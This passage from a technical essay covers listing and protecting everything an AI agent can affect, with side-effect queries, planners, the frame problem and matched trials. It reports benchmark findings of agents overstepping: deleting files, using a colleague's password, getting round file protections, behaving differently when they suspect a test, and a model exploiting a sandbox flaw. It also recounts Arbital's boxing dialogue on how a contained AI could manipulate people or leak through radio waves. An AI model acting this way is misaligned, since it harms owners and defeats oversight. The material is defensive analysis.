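2. Take the smallest subset of the relevant set that is still unexamined. Lock the attributes in it and treat all other unknown attributes as free.
3. Skip this subset if an earlier result settles it. That happens when locking only some of the same attributes gave a policy that changes nothing in the new subset, or gave no policy at all.
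4. Otherwise, solve the linear program and add every unknown attribute that the resulting policy changes to the relevant set.
5. Return to step 2 until no subset is left.

For the house, the algorithm solves the program five times.

| Locked | Best route | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | across the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | through d2, moving b1 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | through d2, moving b2 | b2, d2 |
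| carpet, d2 | none | nothing |
| carpet, b1, b2 | through d2, around the boxes | d2 |

The relevant attributes are the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. They have 16 subsets, and the algorithm skips 11 of them. Seven of these leave the carpet free, so the robot would cross it. Another locks the carpet and b2, which doesn't affect the route that moves b1. The remaining three include both the carpet and d2. Locking those two already leaves no route, and adding more locks cannot create one. Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant because no best route changes them, and d1 is irrelevant because it is already open.

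Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every dominating policy. Suppose the user locks some set L of unknown attributes. Let A be the part of L that the algorithm has marked as relevant, and B the rest. The algorithm has already found the best policy with A locked. That policy changes nothing in B, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked those attributes as relevant too, so it respects every lock in L. Extra locks never make a better policy available, so it is also the best policy for L.

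This proof assumes there is only one best policy. If two routes are equally good, the algorithm records only one of them, and the robot might take the other and change an attribute that the algorithm never marked.

In the worst case, the algorithm solves the program once for every subset of the relevant attributes, which is more than a million times for 20 attributes. In two of the paper's examples with n relevant carpets, it solves the program only n + 1 times.

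### Choosing what to ask

There may still be too many relevant attributes to ask about. Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that already has a safe route and may ask one query about k attributes to find a better route. They choose the query with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse the robot does than it would have done with a different query of the same size, and the maximum is over all possible answers and alternative queries.

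Suppose the house also has a 20-minute route that changes nothing. The other routes take the robot 5 minutes if it crosses the carpet, 8 if it moves b1, 9 if it moves b2 and 12 if it goes around the boxes. The robot may ask about two attributes.

- If it asks about the carpet and d2, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but b1 and d2 are free. The robot walks around the boxes in 12 minutes. Asking about b1 and d2 would have led to the 8-minute route, so the regret is 4 minutes.
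- If it asks about b1 and d2, the worst case is that only the carpet is free. The robot takes the 20-minute route when it could have taken 5 minutes, so the regret is 15.

Every other pair has a maximum regret of 12 or 15 minutes, so the robot should ask about the carpet and d2.

The researchers tested their method in a simulated 6 × 6 grid, where a robot had to travel from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner. Each of the 1,500 trials had ten carpets in random places, and the robot wasn't told which ones it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while other squares had random penalties, so the robot usually preferred the carpets. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so there was always a safe route.

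The method always found a query with the smallest maximum regret. Checking every possible query also finds one, but it took so long that the researchers report its running time only for queries of up to three attributes. A greedy method, which builds the query step by step, often did as well for small queries but did worse for larger ones. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

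In some of these trials every carpet was relevant, and trials with very few relevant carpets were rare, so finding the relevant attributes doesn't always shorten the list of questions much. In the house, it removes three of the seven questions because some objects are nowhere near a useful route.

If the robot doesn't know a safe route at first, it needs to find one or discover that none exists. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) lets the robot ask about one attribute at a time. The robot can stop once it knows that some dominating policy changes only free attributes, or that every dominating policy changes at least one locked attribute. In the house, if the user locks both the carpet and d2, the robot has no reason to ask about the boxes.

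We can picture one of the paper's examples as three rugs. Every route to the switch crosses the hall rug and then either the kitchen rug or the study rug. The user allows dirt on the hall rug with probability 0.5 and on each of the others with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the hall rug first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the answer is no and it can stop immediately. An obvious alternative is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the rug on it where the user is most likely to allow dirt, but this takes 2.24 questions on average.

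To choose well without comparing every possible sequence of questions, the paper gives each attribute a score:

score = P(free) × share of blocking sets that include it + P(locked) × share of routes that change it.

A blocking set is a group of attributes that closes every route if all of them are locked, but leaves a route open if any one of them is not. Here the hall rug is one blocking set, and the kitchen and study rugs together are the other. The hall rug scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each of the others scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the hall rug first.

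In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule and a more elaborate version of it needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Both rules were much faster to compute than that strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. In a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the researchers had to limit the search for routes and blocking sets to five seconds per question, and the more elaborate rule still came closest to the minimum number of questions.

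Both papers assume that the user's answer about one attribute reveals nothing about any other. The robot can therefore ask unnecessary questions, because a user who allows it to move one box may well allow it to move them all. It can also miss conditions on what the user allows. In the 2018 paper's example, a user may be happy to leave the inside doors open, but only if the outside door d3 stays closed. The robot would need to ask about that combination, and there are many more combinations than attributes.

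A person can also give more useful answers than yes or no. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses both where to ask and what kind of answer to request, from simple approval of an action to a correction. It uses the answers to predict how severe side effects would be in places it has not asked about. Predicting saves the person effort, but a prediction can be wrong where an explicit permission would not be.

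### Listing everything reachable or only what is relevant

An owner could use the relevant attributes as the protected list and ignore the others. For the house, that reduces the list from seven attributes to four. But Zhang and colleagues use relevance only to choose questions. Attributes that the robot never asks about remain unknown, and it treats them as locked, so their system protects box b3 even though it is irrelevant. They point out that a rough or hurried analysis can lead to worse questions but not to unsafe behaviour, because the linear program still enforces every lock when the robot acts.

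Removing the irrelevant attributes from the list gives up this protection. The shorter list is enough only if the owner knows the agent's objective, has a correct model of its surroundings, and can rely on the agent to optimise.

Which attributes are relevant depends on the task. If the user next asks the robot to collect a parcel from outside, it may need to open d3. For any reachable attribute, some objective would reward changing it, so the relevant list for all possible objectives together is the same as the reachable list. A relevant list may work for a robot with one fixed job, but not for an assistant that accepts any request.

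Both lists need a correct model, but the relevant list needs a more detailed one. Working out what the robot can reach requires knowing that it can move b3. Working out whether b3 is relevant also requires knowing how long moving it takes compared with everything else the robot could do. If the model overestimates that time, and moving b3 is the quickest way past the boxes, the relevant list is wrong even though the reachable list is right. Both lists omit any attribute that is missing from the model, and Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that incomplete models are inevitable for systems that operate in the open world.

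Real agents also change things that an optimal agent would leave alone. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of the runs designed to tempt them into doing more than the user had asked. Someone who listed only what an optimal agent needs to change would omit a linked ticket, for example, because commenting on it doesn't help get a customer's email answered. Some agents caused changes through incompetence. Kimi K2.5 both failed the task and made an unauthorised change in 7.0% of its runs.

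Similar problems occur when agents write code. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when an agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It notes that the apparent success may reassure the user, so the damage goes unnoticed.

Everitt and colleagues' test for incentives ignores side effects, so it would leave out even some relevant attributes. For example, it would omit the carpet because the robot gains nothing from dirtying it, even though the robot's best route does so.

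Unless the agent is a planner with one fixed objective and a well-tested model, the owner should protect every reachable attribute that matters and use relevance to decide which permissions to consider first. This resembles an allow-list, since the agent may change only what somebody has approved. The disadvantage is that the agent will sometimes take a slow route, interrupt its owner or give up.

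*Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed three models to ask for confirmation on 115 of its tasks. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. This may be a good trade-off for a shop whose staff can finish the remaining requests, but perhaps not for someone who bought the agent to avoid answering questions.

Two methods shorten a long list more safely than dropping the irrelevant attributes. If the owner feels the same about every box, one entry can cover them all. If an attribute changes only through a second one, protecting that second attribute is enough, as with the shop's reviews. Both methods still work if the agent gets a new objective or makes a mistake.

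### Making a planner obey the list

Something then has to enforce the list. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed how to build protections into a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They wanted a practical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being.

A plan satisfies their strict protection, dont-disturb(C), if every instance of the condition C that is true at the start remains true after each action. Locking an attribute completely requires protecting both a condition and its opposite. For a door, dont-disturb(open) and dont-disturb(not open) would together prevent the agent from closing an open door or opening a closed one.

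Under dont-disturb, the agent does not have to repair conditions that are already false. Suppose the owner wants all of a colleague's files to be private, but one is already public. The agent can leave that file alone, but it must not make any others public. Many planners use a stricter constraint called "always", which requires a condition to hold in every state, including the first. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) gives the example of keeping a pallet clear, where the planner discards any plan that puts a crate on it. With "always", one public file at the start would make every plan invalid. "Always" constraints can also contradict one another, whereas an agent can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing.

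Before adding an action to a plan, the planner tests each of the action's effects against each constraint to find when the effect would break it. Suppose the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false. The action breaks the constraint only if Q is also false, so the test returns "not Q". It returns "false" if there is no conflict and "true" if the conflict is certain. Each test takes time at most proportional to the size of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraint, so even a long protected list takes little time to check.

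Suppose a software agent has to reduce disk use below 90%, and the owner wants to keep every file that has no backup. The constraint is that each file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. The planner considers deleting paper.tex. The test returns "paper.tex has no copy on tape", and the planner has four possible responses:

- Disavow: add the action anyway, because its effect was already true at the start. This does not apply, since paper.tex still exists.
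- Confront: if the effect happens only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false. This does not apply either, because deleting a file always removes it.
- Evade: make the test's answer false by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- Refuse: leave out the action and look for another way to free up space.

If the agent cannot reach the target without deleting unsaved files, it must refuse the whole request, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal.

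Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the complete initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action has entirely predictable effects. They also exclude environment rules, so each action's description has to list all its consequences. The shop's cancel tool would need "changes the stock" in its row of the effect table. Otherwise, the planner could cancel an order without detecting that this disturbs a protected stock level. The owner can fix this by adding to each action's row every effect that the environment rules derive from the action's direct effects.

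Their weaker protection, restore, requires a condition to be true again only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal, then adds steps to clean up. If it cannot clean something up, it leaves the mess, since the goal takes priority over restore. It may also leave a mess it could have avoided, because it chooses how to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup.

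This makes restore too weak for a list that is meant to be complete, because reach includes changes at any moment within the horizon. A robot that opens the front door and closes it ten minutes later has restored the door, but the cat may have escaped. Restore is appropriate only where a temporary change does no harm, and the owner has to decide whether that is true for each attribute separately.

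Later planners can do more than test one action at a time. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that learns to recognise states from which it cannot avoid breaking a constraint, so it can turn back earlier. In the paper's experiments, this often worked better than only discarding states that break a constraint.

A language-model agent might not produce a plan that anyone can check in advance, but a separate program can apply a similar test to each tool call. *Sapien* (2026) considers the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include the one that sends money, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien's rules can also depend on what the agent has already done and read. The agent must first look up last week's transactions, and may then send money only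 to someone listed there and only in an amount listed there.

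## Finding effects that the analysis missed

Everything so far depends on the effect table and the environment rules. If the shop leaves an effect out of them, the closure may lack an attribute that the agent can change, and the owner will never consider whether to protect it. The later steps cannot reveal the omission because they all use the same table and rules.

### The assumptions behind blank cells

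The refund agent has three tools and the shop considers twelve attributes, which makes 36 tool-attribute pairs. The effect table records a change for three of them, and the shop has assumed that in the other 33 the tool doesn't change the attribute. An agent with 100 tools and 500 attributes has 50,000 pairs, and nobody will think about each one.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to prove by logic that one person could talk to another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that n actions and m attributes might require m × n such assumptions. Researchers call this the frame problem.

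In 1991 Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, published a shortcut. For each attribute v, the designer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, then assumes that both lists are complete. It follows that

v is true after action a ⇔ a makes v true, or v was already true and a does not make it false.

The shop reasons in the same way when it finds no tool or rule in its records that changes a delivery address and concludes that the agent cannot change one. This method, which Reiter's title called "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", relies on the assumption that the records list everything the agent could use to change an address. Logic cannot show that this assumption is true.

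Indirect effects make the lists harder to complete, which researchers call the ramification problem. In a standard example from the computer scientist Fangzhen Lin, a suitcase springs open when both of its latches are up. Lifting one latch therefore opens the suitcase if the other is already up, but a description of lifting a latch would normally mention only the latch. Someone who starts every test with both latches down and lifts only one will never see the suitcase open.

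Stating that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up doesn't fully solve the problem, because the statement would also hold if lifting one latch pushed the other down. The rule has to specify which change causes which, as the shop's environment rules do, and someone still has to think of each one.

### Effects that the model has no word for

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists six situations in which people give a planner a goal that fails to rule out a harmful side effect. In four of them, the problem is what people know or expect. They may overlook the effect, misunderstand what a term in the model refers to, not know which terms the model contains, or expect the planner to use common sense. In the other two, the problem is the model, which either has no term for the effect or wrongly treats it as impossible.

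Computing the closure lists effects that people would not have thought of, but it can't list an effect that the model has no term for. In an example from Klassen and McIlraith's earlier work, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can choose to clean up a few patches because its model records which squares have oil on them. Without that term, the drive would appear to change only the truck's position.

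People who write a model by hand often develop it together with the goal, so they may include only the effects needed for the goal. A model learned from data may have a much larger vocabulary, so it could reveal side effects that its users had not considered. Klassen and colleagues warn that this depends on how the model is learned. They want researchers to put more effort into learning all of an action's effects, including those irrelevant to the current goal.

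### Effects that the documentation leaves out

One can also fill in the table by experiment. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for 128 functions in eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. They called each function from a range of starting states and compared the data before and after. Of these functions, 49 changed something. None of the functions' descriptions included a warning that a call would delete, send or pay for anything.

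The comparison was more thorough than the one in the benchmark it started from, which ignores hidden variables such as the agent's current folder. But it also excluded four items. One was a stored price quote, which the fare-lookup function saves and the booking function then uses. Leaving it out made sense for the comparison's purpose, but someone computing reach would need to include it because it passes information from one tool to another.

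Tools can also behave differently from their documentation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks for AI agents and found seven that did not match their descriptions. For example, a tool for adding mobile data is supposed to check that the customer's line is active. Somebody had disabled the check, so the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

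Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool, including "frame clauses", which state that everything outside the documented effects stays the same. A program then called the tools and checked whether the rules held. It missed most of the defects that the researchers planted to test it. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, a rule covered the defect but, as with the suitcase, none of the test calls created the situation in which the defect appeared.

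A request sent over a network can take effect late, twice or not at all. Suppose an agent sends a payment service a request to charge a customer and gets no response. The agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and tries again. If the first request was only delayed, the customer pays twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied such failures in 25,930 trials with simulated services. When the service had made the change and only its reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the change in 0.5% of trials, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated the change in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of trials. In 90% of all trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

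Li proves that checking cannot solve this if there is no known limit on how long a request can be delayed. Until a slow request arrives, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost. To always finish the job after a lost request, the agent must therefore resend the request, and it will sometimes do so when the first one is only slow. The remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service carries it out only once. Offering keys for every change reduced duplicates from 28% of trials to 4%.

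An effect table can list the right attribute but underestimate how much it changes. If the shop relies on a refund being at most £50, it has to know whether a network fault can cause a refund to be paid twice.

### Radio waves and readers

Some effects never appear in a tool's code. A computer gives off faint radio waves and heat as it works, and the time it takes to answer may depend on what it is calculating. The article *Rich domain*, also on Arbital, describes an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, that was meant to produce a clock circuit. It arranged the transistors into a radio and used that to make the clock. The algorithm had no understanding of radio, but its search tried real circuits, which respond to radio waves.

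The shop has little reason to worry about radio waves from its server, since few things nearby respond to them. Message timing is a more ordinary problem. The agent cannot reword its template messages, but if it chooses when to send them, it can wake a customer at three in the morning. A table that describes only what the messages contain omits that effect.

The easiest effects to miss are those that pass through people. Suppose the refund tool also records a reason for each refund, such as "faulty" or "wrong size". The owner didn't count this as an attribute because it seemed like just a note. But every month the owner reads a summary of the reasons and stops selling the products most often recorded as faulty. The agent can therefore influence what the shop sells by choosing which reasons to record, although none of its tools can edit the catalogue.

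A person who acts on an agent's output can change anything within their own reach. The agent can't steer all of those changes, since the owner would not destroy the warehouse on reading the word "faulty". To write the right environment rule, the shop has to ask who reads each output, what they decide based on it, and how far a false or selective output could change those decisions. It also has to notice that someone reads the output at all. When Kovalenko and Redchych asked two people and two language models to label the functions that have serious effects, the people judged that filing a support ticket does not reach the support staff, while the models judged that it does.

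### The argument that almost every real domain is rich

These cases suggest that an effect table might never be complete. Several articles on Arbital support that conclusion for agents more intelligent than people, with roughly the following argument.

1. People can be confident that they know what an agent might achieve if they can search all of its best strategies, or if the known rules of the domain place absolute limits on what can happen. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that people can do neither.
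2. The rules of a game limit only the abstract game. An agent that plays it in the real world can also affect the room, the opponent and the computer.
3. Most things in the real world interact with many others, so the same is true of almost every real task.
4. A more intelligent agent can use interactions that people do not know about.
5. People should therefore not trust their own list of what such an agent can affect.

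*Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates the second premise with chess. A player in a real room can choose moves that are especially likely to fool this particular opponent. The player can also drug or shoot the opponent, or bribe them with candy. Other options are to switch the pieces while nobody is looking or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. A computer might use its circuits as a radio to connect to a nearby wireless network. It might also find another way to get whatever winning was supposed to bring.

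For the fourth premise, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing people in the 11th century a drawing of an air conditioner. They could understand cooling a house with river water, but they would not recognise the drawing as a way to cool one because they lack the physics. Similarly, people might examine a plan that uses physics or psychology they don't know and not see what it would do.

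*Almost all real-world domains are rich* concludes that, for any superintelligence with more complicated options than a certain theorem-proving machine, people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot anticipate its strategies. The article, which describes itself as unfinished, uses this figure to make "almost all" precise and does not derive it.

The theorem-proving machine comes from Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue in which Alice keeps restricting an AI and Bob keeps finding something it could still affect. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it can manipulate the people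 who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about people, but it might deduce a great deal from its own code. She cuts the answers to a few bits and then fixes when they arrive, because a delay could also carry information. Even a few bits could do harm if people ask the AI which policy to follow.

In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A mechanical checker outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the apparatus. Bob agrees that this might work but calls the machine useless.

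The AI cannot make people believe a false theorem, but it can withhold a proof. A reader of the dialogue commented that an AI can still cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. The AI therefore influences whether people learn that the theorem is provable, so this attribute belongs in its effect table even after all of Alice's precautions.

Bob's verdict depends on an unusually high standard of usefulness. He wants an AI that can protect the world from other dangerous AIs, and he dismisses a machine that might advance mathematics by two hundred years. A shop that only wants its refunds handled could accept restrictions that Bob would reject as pointless. The argument also depends on the agent being far more intelligent than the people who restrict it. Fewer of the interactions are useful to a less capable agent.

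### Unpredictable effects, lifts and chess programs

One reply is that an agent can disturb many things it cannot steer. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* itself accepts this for a pebble's gravitational pull on the moon. AI Impacts argues more generally that some things, such as the behaviour of a human brain, are so hard to predict that even unlimited intelligence would not bring unlimited skill in acting on the world.

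This reply is weaker when the agent can keep acting. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observes that an expert pinball player does not need to predict the ball's whole path, because the player keeps it away from the places where its path becomes chaotic. Another comment, on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, adds that the better an agent can control an outcome, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Unpredictability restricts an agent much more if it sends one message and never learns what happened, because it cannot correct its course. The shop can therefore limit how often the agent writes to each customer and whether it sees the reply.

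A second reply is that engineers already manage real machines with finite lists of hazards. The European lift standard EN 81-20 lists significant hazards, and lifts that follow such standards run safely for years, even though they are exposed to people, weather and electrical faults. Similarly, chess programs have played many games without trying to influence the referee, because they search only board positions and can output only moves.

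The lists for lifts were incomplete at first. European rules did not require protection against a car moving away with its doors open until 2009, more than a century after passenger lifts came into use. An incomplete list was still good enough for most purposes because lifts get into dangerous situations by accident, and engineers can estimate how often. But an agent that benefits from an unlisted effect may find it far more often than chance would suggest.

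For the same reason, the chess example supports limiting an agent's outputs more than it supports listing bad outcomes. A language model with three refund tools is somewhere between the chess program and the player in the room. It has only three kinds of output, but it was trained on text about reviews, threats and bribery, and its messages reach real people.

### Comparing runs with and without the agent

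Nobody can be sure they have thought of every effect, so the shop should also look for effects without guessing them first. It can do this with a matched trial, in which it runs the same situation once with the agent and once without, then compares everything it has logged.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) used a similar design to study tools. Each comparison kept the task, starting data, injected fault and language model the same, and changed only the interface between the agent and its tools. Interfaces with explicit information about effects and safeguards against repeating them reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Because nothing else changed, the interface must have caused the reduction. Likewise, the only difference in the shop's trial should be the agent.

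1. Copy the shop's systems and choose a set of past refund requests.
2. Run the copy with the agent switched on. Restore the copy and run it again with the same requests, the same clock and the agent switched off.
3. Wait long enough for slow effects. Some of the late requests in Li's simulations took two hours to arrive.
4. List every logged attribute that differs between the two runs, including those that nobody expected to change.
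5. Compare this list with the closure. If a difference caused by the agent is missing from the closure, the table or the rules are incomplete.

Some differences will be due to chance. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 22 to 147 of 800 conversations changed from success to failure, or the reverse, between two runs of the same model under conditions that turned out to make no difference. The shop should also compare pairs of runs without the agent, to learn how much its systems vary on their own. If it tests 500 attributes and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect about 25 false alarms. It can repeat the trial to see which differences return.

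A copy of the database contains no customers, so the shop needs a live trial to find effects that depend on how people respond. It could assign each request at random to the agent or to an employee and compare what happens over the following weeks. Detecting a small effect requires many requests. Suppose 5% of customers normally leave a bad review and the agent raises that to 6%. The shop would need about 8,100 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

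Random assignment within one shop also misses any effect that is the same for both groups, such as staff no longer making certain phone calls once the agent arrives. To detect these effects, the shop has to compare itself with its own earlier records or with a similar shop that has no agent.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop finds no unexpected effects in n runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the shop cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

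(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well once n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without an unexpected effect | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible events a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 clean runs, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still cause 100 unexpected effects a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the effects, since a shop could tolerate 100 unnecessary notes but not 100 deleted accounts.

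Researchers sometimes rely on much shorter records. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies how small changes to harmless instructions can lead agents to do damage. To check that the original instructions were harmless, the researchers ran each one five times and kept those that caused no harm in any run, treating their baseline harm rate as 0%. But five harmless runs of an instruction are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45%.

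The runs must also be independent and similar to real work. If the shop writes 300 test requests by varying ten templates, and the unexpected effect depends on the template, the shop has closer to ten observations than 300. Ten observations without the effect rule out only rates above 26%. For this reason, *Task Success Is Not Enough* calculates its margins of error from its 47 templates instead of its 201 tasks.

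### What the agent does and what it could do

Even 30,000 clean runs would show only how the agent behaves, not what it can affect. Tschantz and colleagues proved that watching a system's inputs and outputs cannot soundly establish that one thing does not influence another.

A few words in the instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless tasks to agents that write and run code. Each task had two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the runs with the statement and 17.1% of those without it. It had the same tools, and so the same reach, in both versions. Someone who tested only the version with the statement could have mistaken the effect of the instructions for a technical limit.

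Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway and had a language model continue it by playing the user and supplying the tools' results. A judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. The agent wondered whether the situation was real in 5 of 900 audits and never stated outright that it was in a test, but agents can have such suspicions without writing them down.

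To learn more about reach, the shop can replace the agent with a program that calls the tools in many orders and with strange inputs, as Kovalenko and Redchych did. It can also ask a capable model, or a hired security tester, to change an attribute outside the closure. A single success proves the closure is wrong, but failure is weaker evidence that it is right, since the tester may have missed a route.

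A comparison can't reveal a change in something that nobody logged. Qu and colleagues recorded the agents' shell commands, but some agents can also read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass the shell. So they also recorded each agent's own event stream and compared the files before and after. The shop should log as much as it can, including whole databases, outgoing connections and staff time, and not just the attributes it already considers important. For everything else, it can ask staff and a sample of customers what has changed since the agent arrived, which may reveal an attribute it never thought to log.

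### How often current agents cause unrequested changes

Several benchmarks from 2026 count the changes that language-model agents make without permission. Most use tasks that tempt agents to overstep, so the rates they report don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, but one old-looking file holds the only copy of a system's passwords. Agents in three of the four products tested deleted it. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself, since the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

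*SNARE* (2026) extended this work with a method that generates scenarios designed to bring out such behaviour. Its results and those of two other tests show how much the rates vary:

| Test | Tasks | Runs | Runs with overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | coding | about 7,500 | 0.2% to 27.7%, by product and model |
| *SNARE* | coding | 10,000 | 19.5% overall |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | office work | 2,211 | 5.5% to 25.9%, by model |
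| Lim and Neo | continued coding sessions | 900 | 1% to 94%, by scenario and model |

The low end of Lim and Neo's range comes from a scenario in which the agent's own login fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions. On a general scale from 1 to 10 for overstepping, the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about 70% of sessions got the lowest score. In another test, two models stopped getting around file protections entirely when the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it, but Kimi K3 continued.

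The structure of the data also matters. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the item they had to change stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related records existed in several tools. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects that people outside the organisation could see. An owner looking for missing effects could start with linked records.

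Kovalenko and Redchych found that when a function the agent needed was missing, models often called a destructive one instead. One small model made 17 unrequested destructive calls in 200 ordinary conversations, but 129 in 200 conversations with a missing function. After removing a tool, the shop should therefore repeat its trials, because the agent may use its remaining tools in new ways. Labelling the destructive functions in their descriptions made no measurable difference for any of the eight models they tested with labels.

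Agents can also get past a barrier that the effect table relies on. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Until someone fixes a flaw like this, an owner who knows of it has to include in the effect table whatever an agent could change by exploiting it.

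## How general tools and longer autonomous work enlarge the reach

The shop found that its agent could reach seven of twelve attributes, given three tools, a 30-day horizon and the staff's habits when the table was written. Because adding an action or lengthening the horizon never shrinks an agent's reach, most changes that make an agent more useful also risk making its protected list incomplete.

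The owner can add a narrow tool, a tool that supplies something the older tools lacked, or a general-purpose tool that opens an unrestricted environment such as a command line or a web browser. The agent can also work for longer, write its own tools, or start other agents. Some of these changes are much easier to foresee than others.

### New tools and tools that combine

If the shop adds a tool that changes the delivery address of an open order, the effect table gets a fourth row, the closure grows from seven attributes to eight, and the owner has one more attribute to protect or declare free. Anyone who reads the tool's code can predict these changes.

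The effect of a new tool is harder to foresee when it supplies something that existing rules need. Spera gives the example of a system that books a trip to Paris, with twelve capabilities joined by eight rules. Once the system understands the traveller's request, it can search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. Comparing prices requires both searches and the traveller's profile, and every booking depends on the price comparison. Without the profile, the closure contains only four capabilities, none of which spends money. Adding the profile expands it to all twelve, including booking flights and hotels and taking out insurance. The profile tool only reads data, so someone who checked it alone would conclude that it changes nothing.

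Spera's framework also identifies the capabilities that are one step beyond an agent's present reach. The shop could make a similar list by finding the rows in its effect table that have only one unmet requirement. Any new tool that meets one of those requirements deserves a closer look, even if it cannot write to anything.

### A command line with staff credentials

Suppose the shop's developer stops building narrow tools and instead gives the agent a command line on the shop's server, with the login of an employee who looks after the website, the orders and the accounts. The agent can now easily change the five attributes that used to be out of its reach.

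| Attribute | How the agent can change it |
|---|---|
| Delivery address | edit the order database |
| Prices | edit the catalogue |
| Other customers' records | edit the customer database |
| Server configuration | edit the settings files |
| The agent's own permissions | create an account with more rights |

Computing the closure now takes two rounds. The first adds ten attributes that the employee's login can change directly. The second adds reviews and staff workload through the same environment rules as before, which puts all twelve attributes within reach.

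The table of twelve attributes is also too short now. With the employee's login, the agent can change the suppliers' bank details, the backups, the mailing list and the logs the shop would check for unexpected changes. If the protected list is a file on the same server, the agent can edit that too. Nobody considered these attributes when the agent had three tools, because none of those tools could affect them.

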